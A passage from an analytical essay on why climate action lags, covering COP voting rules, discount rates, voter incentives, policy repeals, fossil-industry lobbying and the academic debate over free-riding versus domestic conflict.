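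The delay had other causes besides the American threats, and nobody can say how many votes the threats changed. Greece, Cyprus and Malta, which have large shipping industries, had threatened to break with the rest of the EU, and other countries worried about cost and fuel supply. But 63 states supported the charge in April 2025 and only 49 opposed postponing it in October, and the main known change in between was the American campaign.

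### Would majority voting work better?

The failure in Antalya revived calls to let the COP vote. Panama wants decisions to pass by simple majority. Climate Home News' *To reform climate COPs, we should start with the voting rules* proposes either a seven-eighths majority or separate majorities of developed and developing countries, and argues that such a rule would almost certainly have produced stronger language at recent COPs.

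The numbers support that claim for some voting rules but not for others. Suppose the roughly 130 countries behind the Antalya letter had all voted for the Dubai phrase. Under a two-thirds rule, opponents would have needed 66 votes to stop it, about as many countries as remained. Under a seven-eighths rule they would have needed only 19, and the Arab Group alone has 22 members. The roadmap at COP30 had 87 declared supporters, so 44 opponents could have defeated it under the first rule and 13 under the second. Separate majorities of developed and developing countries would have suited the Antalya phrase better. There are only about 40 developed countries, so at least 90 or so of the 130 supporters must have been among the roughly 150 developing ones.

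Winning the vote would not have made Saudi Arabia produce less oil, because a COP decision of this kind is a political signal that governments are free to ignore. Developing countries could vote for $1.3 trillion a year, but they couldn't make the donors pay, and an outvoted donor might leave. Kaveh Guilanpour of the American policy institute C2ES argues in Carbon Brief's *COP experts* that the main obstacles lie in the underlying politics, which no change of procedure can fix. The shipping talks support him, since the IMO could vote and the majority voted for delay. Even when a vote there succeeds, states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn it by objecting in writing.

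Panama's record shows how much a country's view of a rule can depend on the subject. Panama demanded majority voting in Antalya. But it has one of the world's largest ship registries, and the US State Department listed it among the partners that backed considering alternatives to the shipping plan, according to Schuler (2026), in *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*.

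Consensus also gives a decision authority that a vote can't. The EU could accuse Saudi Arabia of retreating from the Dubai phrase only because Saudi Arabia had accepted it. If a majority had imposed the phrase in 2023, the oil producers could have said they never agreed. This authority is weaker when the wording is so vague that each side reads it differently, or when the objectors later refuse to repeat it. A last-resort vote would probably improve the talks somewhat, mostly by making it riskier for a few countries to hold out, but it would do little by itself to cut emissions.

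The UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, defends consensus on the grounds that it produced the Paris Agreement. The reforms he announced on 3 December 2026 keep consensus and give his staff a larger role in advising each year's hosts and in diplomacy between summits, as The Asian Age's *UN Climate Body Unveils Reforms After COP31 Talks Collapse* reports.

### Smaller groups and the Santa Marta conference

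Countries that want to move faster can also meet without the rest. In April 2026, Colombia and the Netherlands co-hosted a conference in Santa Marta, Colombia, on the transition away from fossil fuels, and 57 nations attended. Germany, France, Britain and Brazil took part, and the participants' combined economies are larger than that of the United States, according to The New Republic. Tuvalu and Ireland will host the next conference in 2027. Brazil's roadmap, launched at COP31, has won support from large fossil fuel producers such as India and Nigeria.

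A group like this can write "fossil fuels" into its documents without asking Saudi Arabia. It can also work out practical questions that the COP never reaches, such as how a country that depends on coal exports might replace the income. But attending a conference commits a government to nothing, and the countries that come are mostly those that already favour a transition. Without a way to reward or penalise outsiders, the group is as open to free-riding as the small treaties in Barrett's model. If its members burn less oil, the world price will also tend to fall, giving countries outside the group a reason to burn more.

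## Costs now and benefits decades later

A single world government would end free-riding between countries, but it might still delay cutting emissions, because the cuts would cost people money immediately while most of the benefit would go to people living decades later. In UNEP's scenario with the smallest overshoot, emissions fall by 69% between 2025 and 2040, the Mail & Guardian reports, yet temperatures keep rising until around the middle of the century. A government that took office in 2026 and followed that scenario fully would wait about six four-year terms for warming to peak.

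Governments delay action on climate change for at least three separate reasons. They may value future benefits less than present ones, they may lose office before anyone notices the benefits, and they can't stop their successors from reversing their policies. A government that cared as much about 2100 as about this year could still lose the next election over petrol prices, and even if it won, a later government could undo its work.

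### What future damage is worth today

Economists compare costs and benefits at different dates by using a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they mark down future amounts against present ones. At 4%, $104 next year counts for as much as $100 now. For choices that span generations, they usually start from a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

The discount rate is r = δ + ηg. Pure time preference, δ, is the yearly rate at which people's wellbeing counts for less simply because they live later. Growth in consumption per person is g, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. When people get 2% richer each year, the value of an extra dollar falls by about 2% a year if η is 1 and 4% if η is 2.

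The ηg term depends on a forecast of how rich future people will be. If people in 2126 are much richer than people today, it makes sense to sacrifice less for them. If warming made them poorer than people today, g would be negative, and an extra dollar would be worth more to them than to people now.

The British economist Nicholas Stern reviewed the economics of climate change for his government in 2006. He set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and growth at 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. He accepted only one reason for counting later people less, which was the small chance that a catastrophe would wipe out humanity before they were born. He concluded that strong action would cost about 1% of world output a year, and that doing nothing would cost the equivalent of at least 5%.

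Nordhaus disagreed with Stern and set δ at 1.5% and η at 2, which gives a discount rate of 4.1% with the same growth rate. About half of the gap between their discount rates comes from δ and half from η. Nordhaus chose his values so that the discount rate would match what people earn on investments. He argued that if a factory or a school returns 4%, a society that wants to help its grandchildren shouldn't put the money into emissions cuts that return 1.4%.

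The difference in discount rates compounds over a century. At Stern's rate of 1.4%, $1 trillion of damage in 100 years is worth about $249 billion today ($1 trillion divided by 1.014 to the power of 100). At 4%, it is worth about $20 billion. A government using Stern's rate should therefore be willing to spend about twelve times as much to prevent the same damage as one using 4%. When Nordhaus put Stern's discounting into his own model, the carbon price it produced for 2015 rose about tenfold.

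Both positions have consequences that are hard to accept. Nordhaus imagined a flaw in the climate that would reduce world consumption by 0.1% every year from 2200, forever. Under Stern's values, people today should give up as much as 56% of one year's consumption to prevent it, even though the people they helped would be about 13 times richer. Under Nordhaus's values, the wellbeing of someone alive a century from now counts for less than a quarter as much as that of someone alive today, purely because they live later.

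Stern has the stronger argument about δ, since being born later is no reason to matter less. Nordhaus's point about other investments is harder to dismiss, but it holds only if someone actually invests the money and leaves the proceeds to the people warming will harm. No government has set up such a fund, and a fund couldn't replace a lost ice sheet.

Expert opinion is closer to Stern than to Nordhaus. Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje surveyed more than 200 experts for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The median recommended discount rate was 2%, and over three-quarters of the experts found that figure acceptable. They agreed less about how to derive it, and most did not follow the simple Ramsey formula. The Biden administration adopted 2% for federal cost-benefit analysis in 2023. In January 2025, Trump ordered a return to the 2003 rules, which use rates of 3% and 7%.

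| Discount rate | Who has used it | Value today of $1 trillion of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | Stern | $249 billion |
| 2% | Median expert in 2018, US government from 2023 | $138 billion |
| 3% | US government, lower rate since 2025 | $52 billion |
| 4% | Nordhaus, roughly | $20 billion |
| 7% | US government, higher rate since 2025 | $1.2 billion |

A government that wants to justify doing little can pick a discount rate near the bottom of the table. But the rates economists defend can't explain why governments have done so little. Even at his higher rate, Nordhaus thought countries acting alone would set carbon prices at only about an eighth of the right level, and that this was roughly what they were doing in 2015.

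### Rewards that go to someone else

People may discount the future in ways that no formula captures. *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* (Jacquet et al., 2013) reports an experiment on how groups behave when the reward for cooperating comes late or goes to other people. The experiment used the rules of Milinski's climate game, in which six players receive €40 each and try to contribute a total of €120, but added a bonus of €45 per player for groups that reached the target. Groups that fell short had a 90% chance of losing the bonus. Players kept whatever they hadn't contributed.

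Some groups received the bonus in cash the next day and others seven weeks later. In the remaining groups, the organisers spent it on planting oak trees, which would take carbon dioxide out of the air over many decades. The results come from the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection*:

| What happened to the €45 | Groups that reached €120 | Average fund |
|---|---|---|
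| Cash the next day | 7 of 10 | €108 |
| Cash after seven weeks | 4 of 10 | €83 |
| Oak trees | 0 of 11 | €57 |

The seven-week wait matters less than it seems to. With ten groups in each version, a gap as large as seven successes to four would turn up more than one time in three even if the wait had no effect. If the effect is real, it would reflect plain impatience and have little to do with the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus, because at 4% a year a seven-week delay makes €45 worth only about 24 cents less.

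The failure of all eleven oak-tree groups is much less likely to be chance, but the benefit in this version differed in more than its timing. The players would never own the trees, so the game tested generosity towards strangers as well as patience. A player who cared only about money would have contributed nothing, but the average player gave €9.50, nearly half of a fair share, and one group reached €116. These players did value the future, though not enough to reach the target. They were also anonymous, and Jacquet expects that groups would cooperate more if players had reputations to protect.

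Jochem Marotzke, one of her co-authors, concluded that climate protection will work only if the people who make the effort also benefit soon, for example by exporting clean technology.

Some of what looks like impatience in a group is free-riding. In *Sustainability as a dynamic game*, Buechel, Dubois and colleagues (2025) had participants maintain a resource over many periods, either alone or in groups of four. Overuse in one period left less for the next. People playing alone were more likely than those in groups to contribute enough to maintain the resource, and less likely to contribute nothing. They faced the same choice between now and later, but nobody else could take advantage of their restraint.

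### What voters reward

Future generations can't vote, and living voters may not reward politicians for preventing harm even in the next few years. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied federal spending on storms, floods and other disasters in about 3,100 American counties. They compared it with the results of the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 to see whether the president's party did better in a county after spending there rose.

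Healy and Malhotra found that spending on disaster relief won votes for the president's party, but they detected no gain from spending on preparation, such as flood defences. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, and it took roughly $27,000 of relief to win one extra vote. Government spending largely matched these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparation between 1985 and 2004, a ratio of about 16 to 1.

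Preparation was the better use of money. By their estimate, each dollar prevented about $7 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 in all. The $7 figure is imprecise, with a margin of error from about $1.60 to $13. It is also an average, and the next dollar would have prevented less if the government had already funded the most urgent projects. But most of the return came within about a decade, so it matters little whether the discount rate is 1.4% or 4%. How a government weighs the interests of people in 2100 therefore doesn't explain why it neglects this kind of spending.

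The paper's own tests don't support the idea, suggested by the word "myopic" in its title, that voters can't see past the next election. The results were about the same whether the analysis covered spending in the last year before a vote or over three years. Voters also ignored preparation projects that started and finished within one presidential term, when the president could have taken the credit. They rewarded money paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for farmers who had lost their crops, but not relief that a whole community shared, such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparation money went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would have rewarded it in that form.

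If that explanation is right, emissions cuts have a political weakness besides their timing, which is that no voter can point to a personal share of the benefit.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, doubt that voters are indifferent to prevention. In their survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Support dropped only modestly after people read opposing arguments. Ballot measures to fund disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures did.

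Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters don't hear about prevention, whereas relief follows a disaster already in the news. Politicians may make this worse by misreading the public. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention.

The two studies are compatible, because someone can tell a pollster that prevention should come first without knowing who paid for the local levee. Survey respondents also had information that voters may lack, since the researchers explained what prevention was before asking about it. Gilens and colleagues warn that climate policy divides Americans far more than disaster prevention does, so the majorities they found for prevention may not extend to climate policy.

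Worsening disasters might change voters' minds, but the effect can fade quickly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called flood protection the top concern. The questions differed, so the size of the drop is uncertain. In a newer climate game by Milinski, Stefania Innocenti and colleagues, even repeated damage did not reliably make groups do more, according to the Max Planck Society's *'Extortionate' free riders undermine climate protection*.

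### When voting protects the future

Elections can also restrain people who would use up a resource before the next generation gets it. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) showed this with a game in which selfishness harms only later players.

In the game, each generation was a group of five people who shared a pool of 100 units, and each person could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for the next five people. If they took more, it stayed empty and every later group got nothing. After each generation, there was an 80% chance that another would follow. A fair share was 10 units each, but a player could double their earnings by taking 20, and any harm fell entirely on the strangers in later groups.

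When players chose individually, 68% of them took 10 units or fewer, but most pools still collapsed. Of the 18 games that went on to a second generation, only four had a full pool to pass on. Two full pools remained in the third generation and none in the fourth.

In another 20 games, all five players voted on how much to take, and each then received the median amount. All 20 pools lasted to the end.

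Simple arithmetic explains why the rule made such a difference. Suppose each player takes either 10 units or 20. With individual choice, one player taking 20 destroys the pool, so all five must hold back. If each does so with a probability of 68%, the pool has only about a 15% chance of surviving. With median voting, three out of five are enough, and the chance rises to 81%. Voting also made people more willing to hold back, because nobody had to fear being the only one. The share who did so rose to 88%, which raises the pool's chance to almost 99%.

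Voting worked only when it bound all five players. When it bound only three and the other two took what they liked, most pools failed. In simulations based on the players' real choices, 84% of pools lasted 15 generations under full voting and 1.5% under partial voting. Hauser and colleagues compare partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol, which seems fair because the treaty let the United States stay out and Canada leave.

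They also found, in data covering 128 countries, that more democratic countries tend to have more sustainable energy policies. The link held after they accounted for income, inequality, corruption and several other differences. It is a correlation, and something they didn't measure could explain it, but it counts against the idea that elections make governments short-sighted.

The game leaves out much of what makes climate votes hard. Every player gave up the same amount, so no group lost its livelihood for the sake of the rest, and everyone knew exactly how much the group could safely take from the pool. The students in Magdeburg who didn't know their threshold did far worse.

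### Promises that the next government can break

Each generation in Hauser's main voting game held its own vote, so a later generation could have abandoned the restraint of earlier ones. None did, though real governments have been less consistent.

In Australia, both main parties promised a carbon trading scheme in the 2007 election. A Labor government introduced a carbon price in July 2012, at 23 Australian dollars a tonne for several hundred large emitters. Tony Abbott's conservative coalition won the 2013 election after promising to abolish it, and parliament repealed it in July 2014. Australia had no comparable limits on large industrial sites until another Labor government tightened the rules in 2023.

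Canada's Liberal Party both introduced and ended the country's consumer carbon charge. Justin Trudeau's government introduced it in 2019 at 20 Canadian dollars a tonne. It had reached 80 by 2024 and was due to rise to 170 by 2030. Mark Carney replaced Trudeau in March 2025 and cut the charge to zero on his first day in office, weeks before an election. The separate carbon price for industry stayed in place.

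The government had returned about 90% of the consumer charge to households as regular payments, but these didn't save the policy. Healy and Malhotra found that American voters rewarded money paid to individuals, which might suggest that such payments would protect it.

In the United States, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered tax credits for new wind and solar farms into the 2030s. Congress cut them short in July 2025. To qualify, developers had to start building within a year or finish by the end of 2027. The credit for buying an electric car ended that September. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for federal limits on car emissions.

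It is too early to measure how the American reversals will affect emissions. US emissions rose in 2025, but Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* attributes the increase to higher electricity demand and a rebound in coal power, and most of the repeals had barely taken effect. According to Carbon Brief, UNEP expected in 2025 that falling emissions in other countries would outweigh the American changes in the coming years.

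Repeal can do harm before it happens, because companies plan for it. Imagine a steelmaker that can spend $100 million on cleaner equipment and save $10 million a year in carbon charges for 20 years. If the charge is certain to last, the equipment saves $200 million and is worth buying. Now suppose there is an election every four years, and each of the next four brings an even chance of permanent repeal. The company can count on the first four years of savings, but has only a 50% chance of the next four, 25% of the four after that, and so on. Its expected savings fall to about $78 million, even before allowing for interest, so it keeps the old equipment and pays the charge, and its emissions don't fall.

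This also makes the policy easier to repeal. A company that has bought cleaner equipment wants the carbon charge to continue because its competitors pay more than it does, while a company that put off buying it would rather see the charge repealed.

Some climate policies have lasted much longer. The European carbon market has run since 2005 through many changes of government, partly because repeal would need the approval of the European Parliament and a large majority of member states. Voting rules that make strong policies hard to adopt, as consensus is blamed for doing in climate agreements, can also make them hard to undo. Equipment lasts too, and a solar farm that opened before Congress cut the credits keeps producing electricity.

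### What the delay has cost

Every year of high emissions uses up more of the carbon budget, so later cuts have to be steeper. If emissions fall by the same percentage each year, total future emissions equal current annual emissions divided by that percentage. To stay within the budget, the percentage must equal current annual emissions divided by the remaining budget.

In the 2026 figures, emissions are 43.3 billion tonnes a year and the remaining budget for 1.7°C is 510 billion tonnes. Staying within that budget without removing any carbon dioxide from the air would require cutting emissions by about 8.5% a year, starting immediately. After five more years at the current rate, about 294 billion tonnes would remain, and the necessary cut would be 15% a year.

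The official estimates have followed the same pattern:

| Cuts begin in | Goal | Average yearly cut |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2°C | 2% |
| 2020 | 2°C | 3% |
| 2020 | 1.5°C | 7.6% |
| 2025 | A peak of 1.7–1.8°C, then back to 1.5°C by 2100 | Almost 6% |

The 7.6% comes from UNEP's 2019 report, and the last figure is the annual equivalent of a 45% cut over ten years. The required cut looks smaller than it did in 2019 only because the goal is weaker. The new scenario accepts an overshoot and relies on removing carbon dioxide later. Even so, to stay below 2°C, the world would now have to cut emissions about three times as fast as if it had started in 2010. Inger Andersen, who heads UNEP, explained this to The Guardian in October 2026 by saying "We procrastinated", as quoted in *UNEP says emissions must nearly halve by 2035 to limit global warming* (2026).

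There is a case for waiting. Nordhaus favoured starting with small cuts and deepening them, partly because later generations would be richer and have better technology. Solar panels did become far cheaper after 2010, but partly because people were buying them. Waiting also allows more coal power stations to be built, and each may run for another 40 years.

UNEP estimates that every five years at current emissions adds about 0.1°C to peak warming. Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist who worked on UNEP's overshoot report, treats that estimate as a minimum in Fortune (2026). Reversing the 0.1°C later would require removing roughly the same five years' worth of emissions from the air and storing it permanently, according to IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. Five years of current emissions is about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The newer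 removal methods now remove two million tonnes a year, and at that rate undoing five years of delay would take 100,000 years.

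## Domestic opposition, and whether free-riding is the main cause

Delays in cutting emissions do the world a great deal of harm, but some people profit from them. A coal company that gets a carbon charge postponed for five years keeps five more years of sales, whatever other countries do. Several political scientists argue that struggles within countries, between those who would gain from a climate policy and those who would lose, explain weak policy better than free-riding between countries does. They call these struggles distributive conflicts.

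### Why a few losers can defeat many winners

Suppose closing a country's coal mines would cost 10,000 miners and shareholders $50,000 each, and would spare 100 million citizens $10 each in damage. Closing the mines is worthwhile for the country, which would gain $1 billion and lose $500 million. But someone with $50,000 at stake has good reason to fund a lobby group and to vote on this issue alone. Hardly anyone will do that for $10, especially if others might do it instead. Mancur Olson, who studied how groups organise, argued that large groups therefore have little influence when each member has only a small stake. Free-riding matters in this account too, but it happens among the citizens who would benefit from the policy rather than among countries.

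*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) describes climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that cause warming, such as oil fields, coal plants and beef farms, and owners of assets that warming threatens, such as coastal property and fisheries. Assets here include people's skills, so a coal miner who can't easily retrain counts as an owner.

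Each side's political power depends partly on the value of its assets, which policy can change. A strict climate law makes coal plants less valuable, which leaves their owners with less money and influence to fight the next law. If the law fails, the plants keep their value and their owners remain powerful. A victory for either side can therefore make its next victory easier. If neither side wins for long, policy swings back and forth, as it has in Australia and the United States.

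Political conflict is more intense when people could lose an asset completely. Colgan and colleagues cite an estimate that limiting warming to 2°C could wipe out $4 trillion of the fossil fuel industry's investments. In the Polish town of Bełchatów, the company that runs the coal mine and power plants employs 8,000 people directly, and the rest of the 60,000 residents depend on it indirectly. Coal is also part of the town's identity, and the town venerates the miners' patron saint. But assets don't fully explain support for climate policy, which is relatively strong in Norway even though the country has a great deal of oil.

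The weaker half of this theory concerns people whose property is at risk from warming. In a response to the article, Paterson finds little sign that they have influenced policy. The Netherlands, much of which lies below sea level, has been a lukewarm participant in climate politics, and the Maldives' emissions rose steeply between 1990 and 2016 as the country expanded tourism. Part of the reason is that by the time homeowners in Miami feel they are about to lose everything, it will be too late for emissions cuts to save their houses. Paterson would replace people with at-risk property in the theory with the owners of solar farms, railways and other assets that a low-carbon economy needs. These owners profit from climate policy right away.

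In her later book, *Existential Politics*, Green accepts that these owners matter but describes them as fewer and politically weaker than the owners of fossil assets.

### The Global Climate Coalition and Exxon

American companies and trade associations began organising against emissions limits before there was a climate treaty. Their best-known group was the Global Climate Coalition, founded in 1989. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) reports that the coalition disputed climate science, commissioned economic studies that supported its case, ran public relations campaigns and lobbied politicians. In its first year it paid for an analysis of what a 20% cut in carbon emissions within a decade would cost Americans, according to Grist's *How the Global Climate Coalition derailed climate action*. The coalition disbanded in 2002, the year after Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol.

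Brulle concludes that the coalition played an important part in obstructing climate action in the United States and abroad, but the size of its effect is uncertain. It spent only $500,000 to $2 million a year, so it may have been remarkably effective, or it may have been pressing politicians who already agreed with it. Governments hesitate to harm large industries even without lobbying. The Senate's 95–0 vote before Kyoto came at the height of the coalition's activity, but senators from coal and car-making states had their own reasons for voting as they did.

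The coalition's dates also don't fit the account in Colgan and colleagues' article, in which fossil fuel owners put little effort into fighting environmentalists until the late 1990s. Spending grew later. By 2019 the five largest private oil companies were spending more than $200 million a year on climate-related lobbying, according to a report the article cites.

Oil companies understood the science they disputed. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications by the company's researchers. It found 16 temperature projections, reported between 1977 and 2003, and compared them with the warming that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate. The average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade, which matched independent scientists' projections within the margin of error.

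Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which is zero for a projection no better than assuming that temperatures wouldn't change and 100% for a perfect one. Projections that the company's scientists modelled themselves averaged 72%. Those that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%, according to the Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023).

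Exxon's scientists also rejected the idea of a coming ice age and predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000. In public, the company exaggerated the uncertainties and attacked climate models. Five of the twelve documents containing projections were published papers, so not all of its research was secret. Two of the three researchers who analyzed the projections have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, so they aren't neutral, but the projections and the temperatures are on record and anyone can compare them.

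This is good evidence that Exxon knew its public doubts were misleading. It doesn't show how much stronger climate policy would have been if the company had been candid.

### The argument that free-riding is the wrong diagnosis

Industry opposition to climate policy doesn't prove that free-riding was unimportant, since both could have held governments back. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) asked whether there is good evidence for free-riding at all. They took the theory to predict that governments will act when others act and wait when others wait, and that they will do little unless a treaty deals with free-riders.

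"Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma" (Aklin and Mildenberger, 2020) used policy data, archives and interviews with people close to the decisions to test whether free-riding explains climate policy, and found weak support for it. Governments adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries were doing and whether or not a treaty was in place. Where the evidence did fit free-riding, it fitted domestic conflict over climate policy equally well.

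Several episodes support the view that free-riding is not the main cause of inaction on climate change. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, and Norway and Sweden followed in 1991, before the UNFCCC existed. The European Union and Japan ratified Kyoto after the United States had refused to. No other country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement either time it withdrew.

Other episodes look more like bargaining. In 2010 the European Union pledged to cut its emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other countries also acted. It never adopted the higher target. Europe may have been waiting for the others, which would fit the free-rider theory, but domestic conflict could have produced the same result, because coal-dependent Poland and much of heavy industry opposed deeper cuts. Aklin and Mildenberger had this kind of case in mind when they wrote that the evidence can't separate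 the theories.

### The reply: free-riders needn't watch one another

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, answered that standard free-rider models make neither of these predictions. If they are right, the failure of both predictions is not evidence for or against free-riding.

Nordhaus's formula for a country acting alone shows why, because it doesn't include other countries' policies. In the example of ten equal countries, each one's carbon price is $20, a tenth of the $200 of harm, whether the other nine do nothing or cut their emissions to zero. If all governments were pure free-riders, they would therefore adopt modest policies without a treaty and ignore one another, which is close to what Aklin and Mildenberger found.

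In some models, free-riders do less when others do more. Suppose each further tonne of emissions does more harm than the one before. If nine countries cut deeply, the next tonne might do $150 of harm instead of $200, and the tenth country would lower its carbon price from $20 to $15. Countries match one another's efforts in assurance games, and in repeated games where they use the threat of retaliation to escape the dilemma. The absence of matching may only mean that they haven't escaped the dilemma.

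Kennard and Schnakenberg are right about the models, but their reply makes the free-rider theory harder to test. If the theory is compatible with both action and inaction, and with governments that ignore one another, its supporters need to name some other observation that would count against it. Aklin and Mildenberger maintained their position in their 2023 answer, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*.

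### Evidence that could tell the accounts apart

The free-riding explanation can be tested by looking at how effort varies with a country's size. In Nordhaus's model, a country with a quarter of world output sets a carbon price 25 times as high as a country with 1%. *Collective action in an asymmetric world* finds some support for this pattern in the pledges countries made before the Paris summit. It concludes that countries with a small stake in the climate intended to "ride cheaply", contributing less than their share.

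Actual carbon prices fit the prediction much worse. Sweden has about half a percent of world output, so if a tonne does $200 of harm worldwide, the formula predicts a Swedish carbon price of about $1. Sweden's carbon tax is over $100. The United States, with roughly a quarter of world output, has no national carbon price. Sweden's tax falls mainly on motor fuel and heating, while much of Swedish heavy industry instead pays the lower price in the European carbon market. That pattern is easier to explain by who has influence over Swedish policy than by Sweden's share of global damage.

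Subsidies are a harder problem for the free-rider theory. Free-riding can explain a carbon price that is too low but not a negative one, because even a country acting alone should charge a little for emissions. Yet many governments subsidise coal, oil or gas, which amounts to a negative carbon price.

The accounts also differ on what a reluctant government would want other countries to do. A free-rider wants them to cut emissions as much as possible, while an oil exporter wants nobody to cut, because it loses a customer whenever a country stops burning oil. Colgan and colleagues cite Saudi Arabia's efforts to undermine the UN scientific report on limiting warming to 1.5°C as obstruction that scholars might mistake for free-riding. The American campaign against the shipping charge looks similar, although American shippers would have had to pay the charge too.

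Rowan (2025), in *From Gridlock to Ratchet*, tested how countries respond to one another's pledges. Under the Paris Agreement, governments submitted pledges in 2015 and updated them around the Glasgow summit of 2021, so he could check whether a country's second pledge depended on what its partners had promised in the first. He derived a different prediction from each account:

| Account | What a country does if its partners promised large cuts |
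|---|---|
| Free-riding, driven by trade competition | Promises less |
| Conditional cooperation | Promises more |
| Domestic conflict | Takes no notice |

Of the 112 countries whose pledges Rowan could measure in both rounds, 73 strengthened them, 9 left them unchanged and 30 weakened them. If a country's trading partners had set targets one percentage point stronger on average, its own new target tended to be about one point stronger, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 1.6. This link faded once Rowan accounted for political ties, which he measured by how many international organisations two countries both belong to, but the link with political partners mostly remained.

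This result is awkward for both sides, since it suggests that governments watch one another but don't exploit one another's efforts. It is also fragile, because countries that belong to the same organisations often share a region and similar voters, and may have acted alike for those reasons. When Rowan allowed for differences between regions, the estimate for political partners was about the same size but no longer statistically clear. The 2025 pledges also cast doubt on the result. If strong pledges encourage more strong pledges, the improvements of 2021 should have led to another round of them, but the new pledges hardly changed projected warming.

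*The Power of Peers* (Van Coppenolle, 2025) used similar methods and found that pledges converged among countries in the same region and among those with similar politics, but diverged among countries with similar incomes. That divergence is closer to what free-riding would predict.

*Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges* finds that other countries pledged between 2.5 and 10.8 tonnes of emissions cuts for each tonne the United States pledged, depending on the year and the round of pledges. This doesn't establish reciprocity. The United States produces only about an eighth of the world's emissions, so if every country had independently promised the same percentage cut, the others would have pledged about seven tonnes for each American one. The ratio can't show how much they would have promised if the United States had promised nothing.

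It is also hard to tell how much treaties lead countries to adopt climate policies. The IPCC's *International cooperation* reports with high confidence that countries taking part in international agreements are more likely to have national climate policies, but governments that want such policies are also more likely to join.

### What the public says it wants

If organised industries are overriding the public, we would expect most people to want more climate action than they get. The economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk surveyed almost 130,000 people in 125 countries, which together produce 96% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. IZA's *Global Climate Change Survey* reports that 89% wanted their government to do more, and 86% thought that people in their country should try to fight global warming.

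The survey also asked whether people would give 1% of their income every month to fight global warming, and 69% said yes. The share was lower in the richest fifth of countries, at 62%. A 1% contribution would raise roughly as much as strong action would cost, according to Stern's 2006 estimate.

People in every country underestimated how many of their compatriots would give 1%. On average they guessed 43%, which is 26 points too low, according to Our World in Data. A majority was willing to pay in 114 of the 125 countries, but in 110 countries most people thought that only a minority was willing.

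The four economists think this pessimism does harm, because people contribute more when they expect others to. But they also warn, in Evans's *Why global support for climate action is ‘systematically underestimated’* (2024), against treating the survey answers as support for any particular policy. People care whether a carbon tax seems fair and who is backing it, and the survey had to leave out both.

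Saying yes also did not commit respondents to anything. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes a newer study by Kevin Tiede and colleagues, which surveyed more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States and gave some of them the chance to act on their answer. In one survey, 37% said they would donate 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, but only 4% did. Respondents overestimated how many others had donated, guessing 23%, and slightly underestimated how many had said they would.

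Tiede and colleagues think much of the misjudgement has little to do with climate. People tend to underestimate large shares and overestimate small ones, so a survey that finds very high support will also find that people underestimate it. Telling participants that 68% of people were willing to give made more of them say they were willing too, but had no obvious effect on donations.

The gap between 37% and 4% is large enough to make the 69% a poor forecast of what voters would accept. Still, refusing to donate to WWF on the spot doesn't prove that someone would oppose a tax that everybody pays, since some people may dislike the charity or want more time to decide. Both surveys fit the distributive account, in which most people mildly favour climate policy and a few oppose it intensely. They are also compatible with free-riding, since a government may decline to spend its citizens' money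 on a global benefit even when they say they wouldn't mind.

### Do voters want their country to wait for others?

Many governments say, and may believe, that their effort depends on what other countries do. More than 120 have made part of their national pledge conditional on receiving money or on stronger action elsewhere. If voters think the same way, free-riding abroad would weaken support for climate policy at home.

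*Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reviews survey experiments on whether people want their country's climate action to depend on what other countries do. The results conflict. Tingley and Tomz studied 26 countries and found that people did not want their own country to do less when others fell short, although they wanted it to do more when others did more. In another experiment, Scandinavians cared about reciprocity but Americans and Canadians mostly didn't. A third found that some Americans would cooperate only if others did, but almost no Chinese respondents felt that way. Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout found that people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States did want other countries to reciprocate, mainly because they thought it fair.

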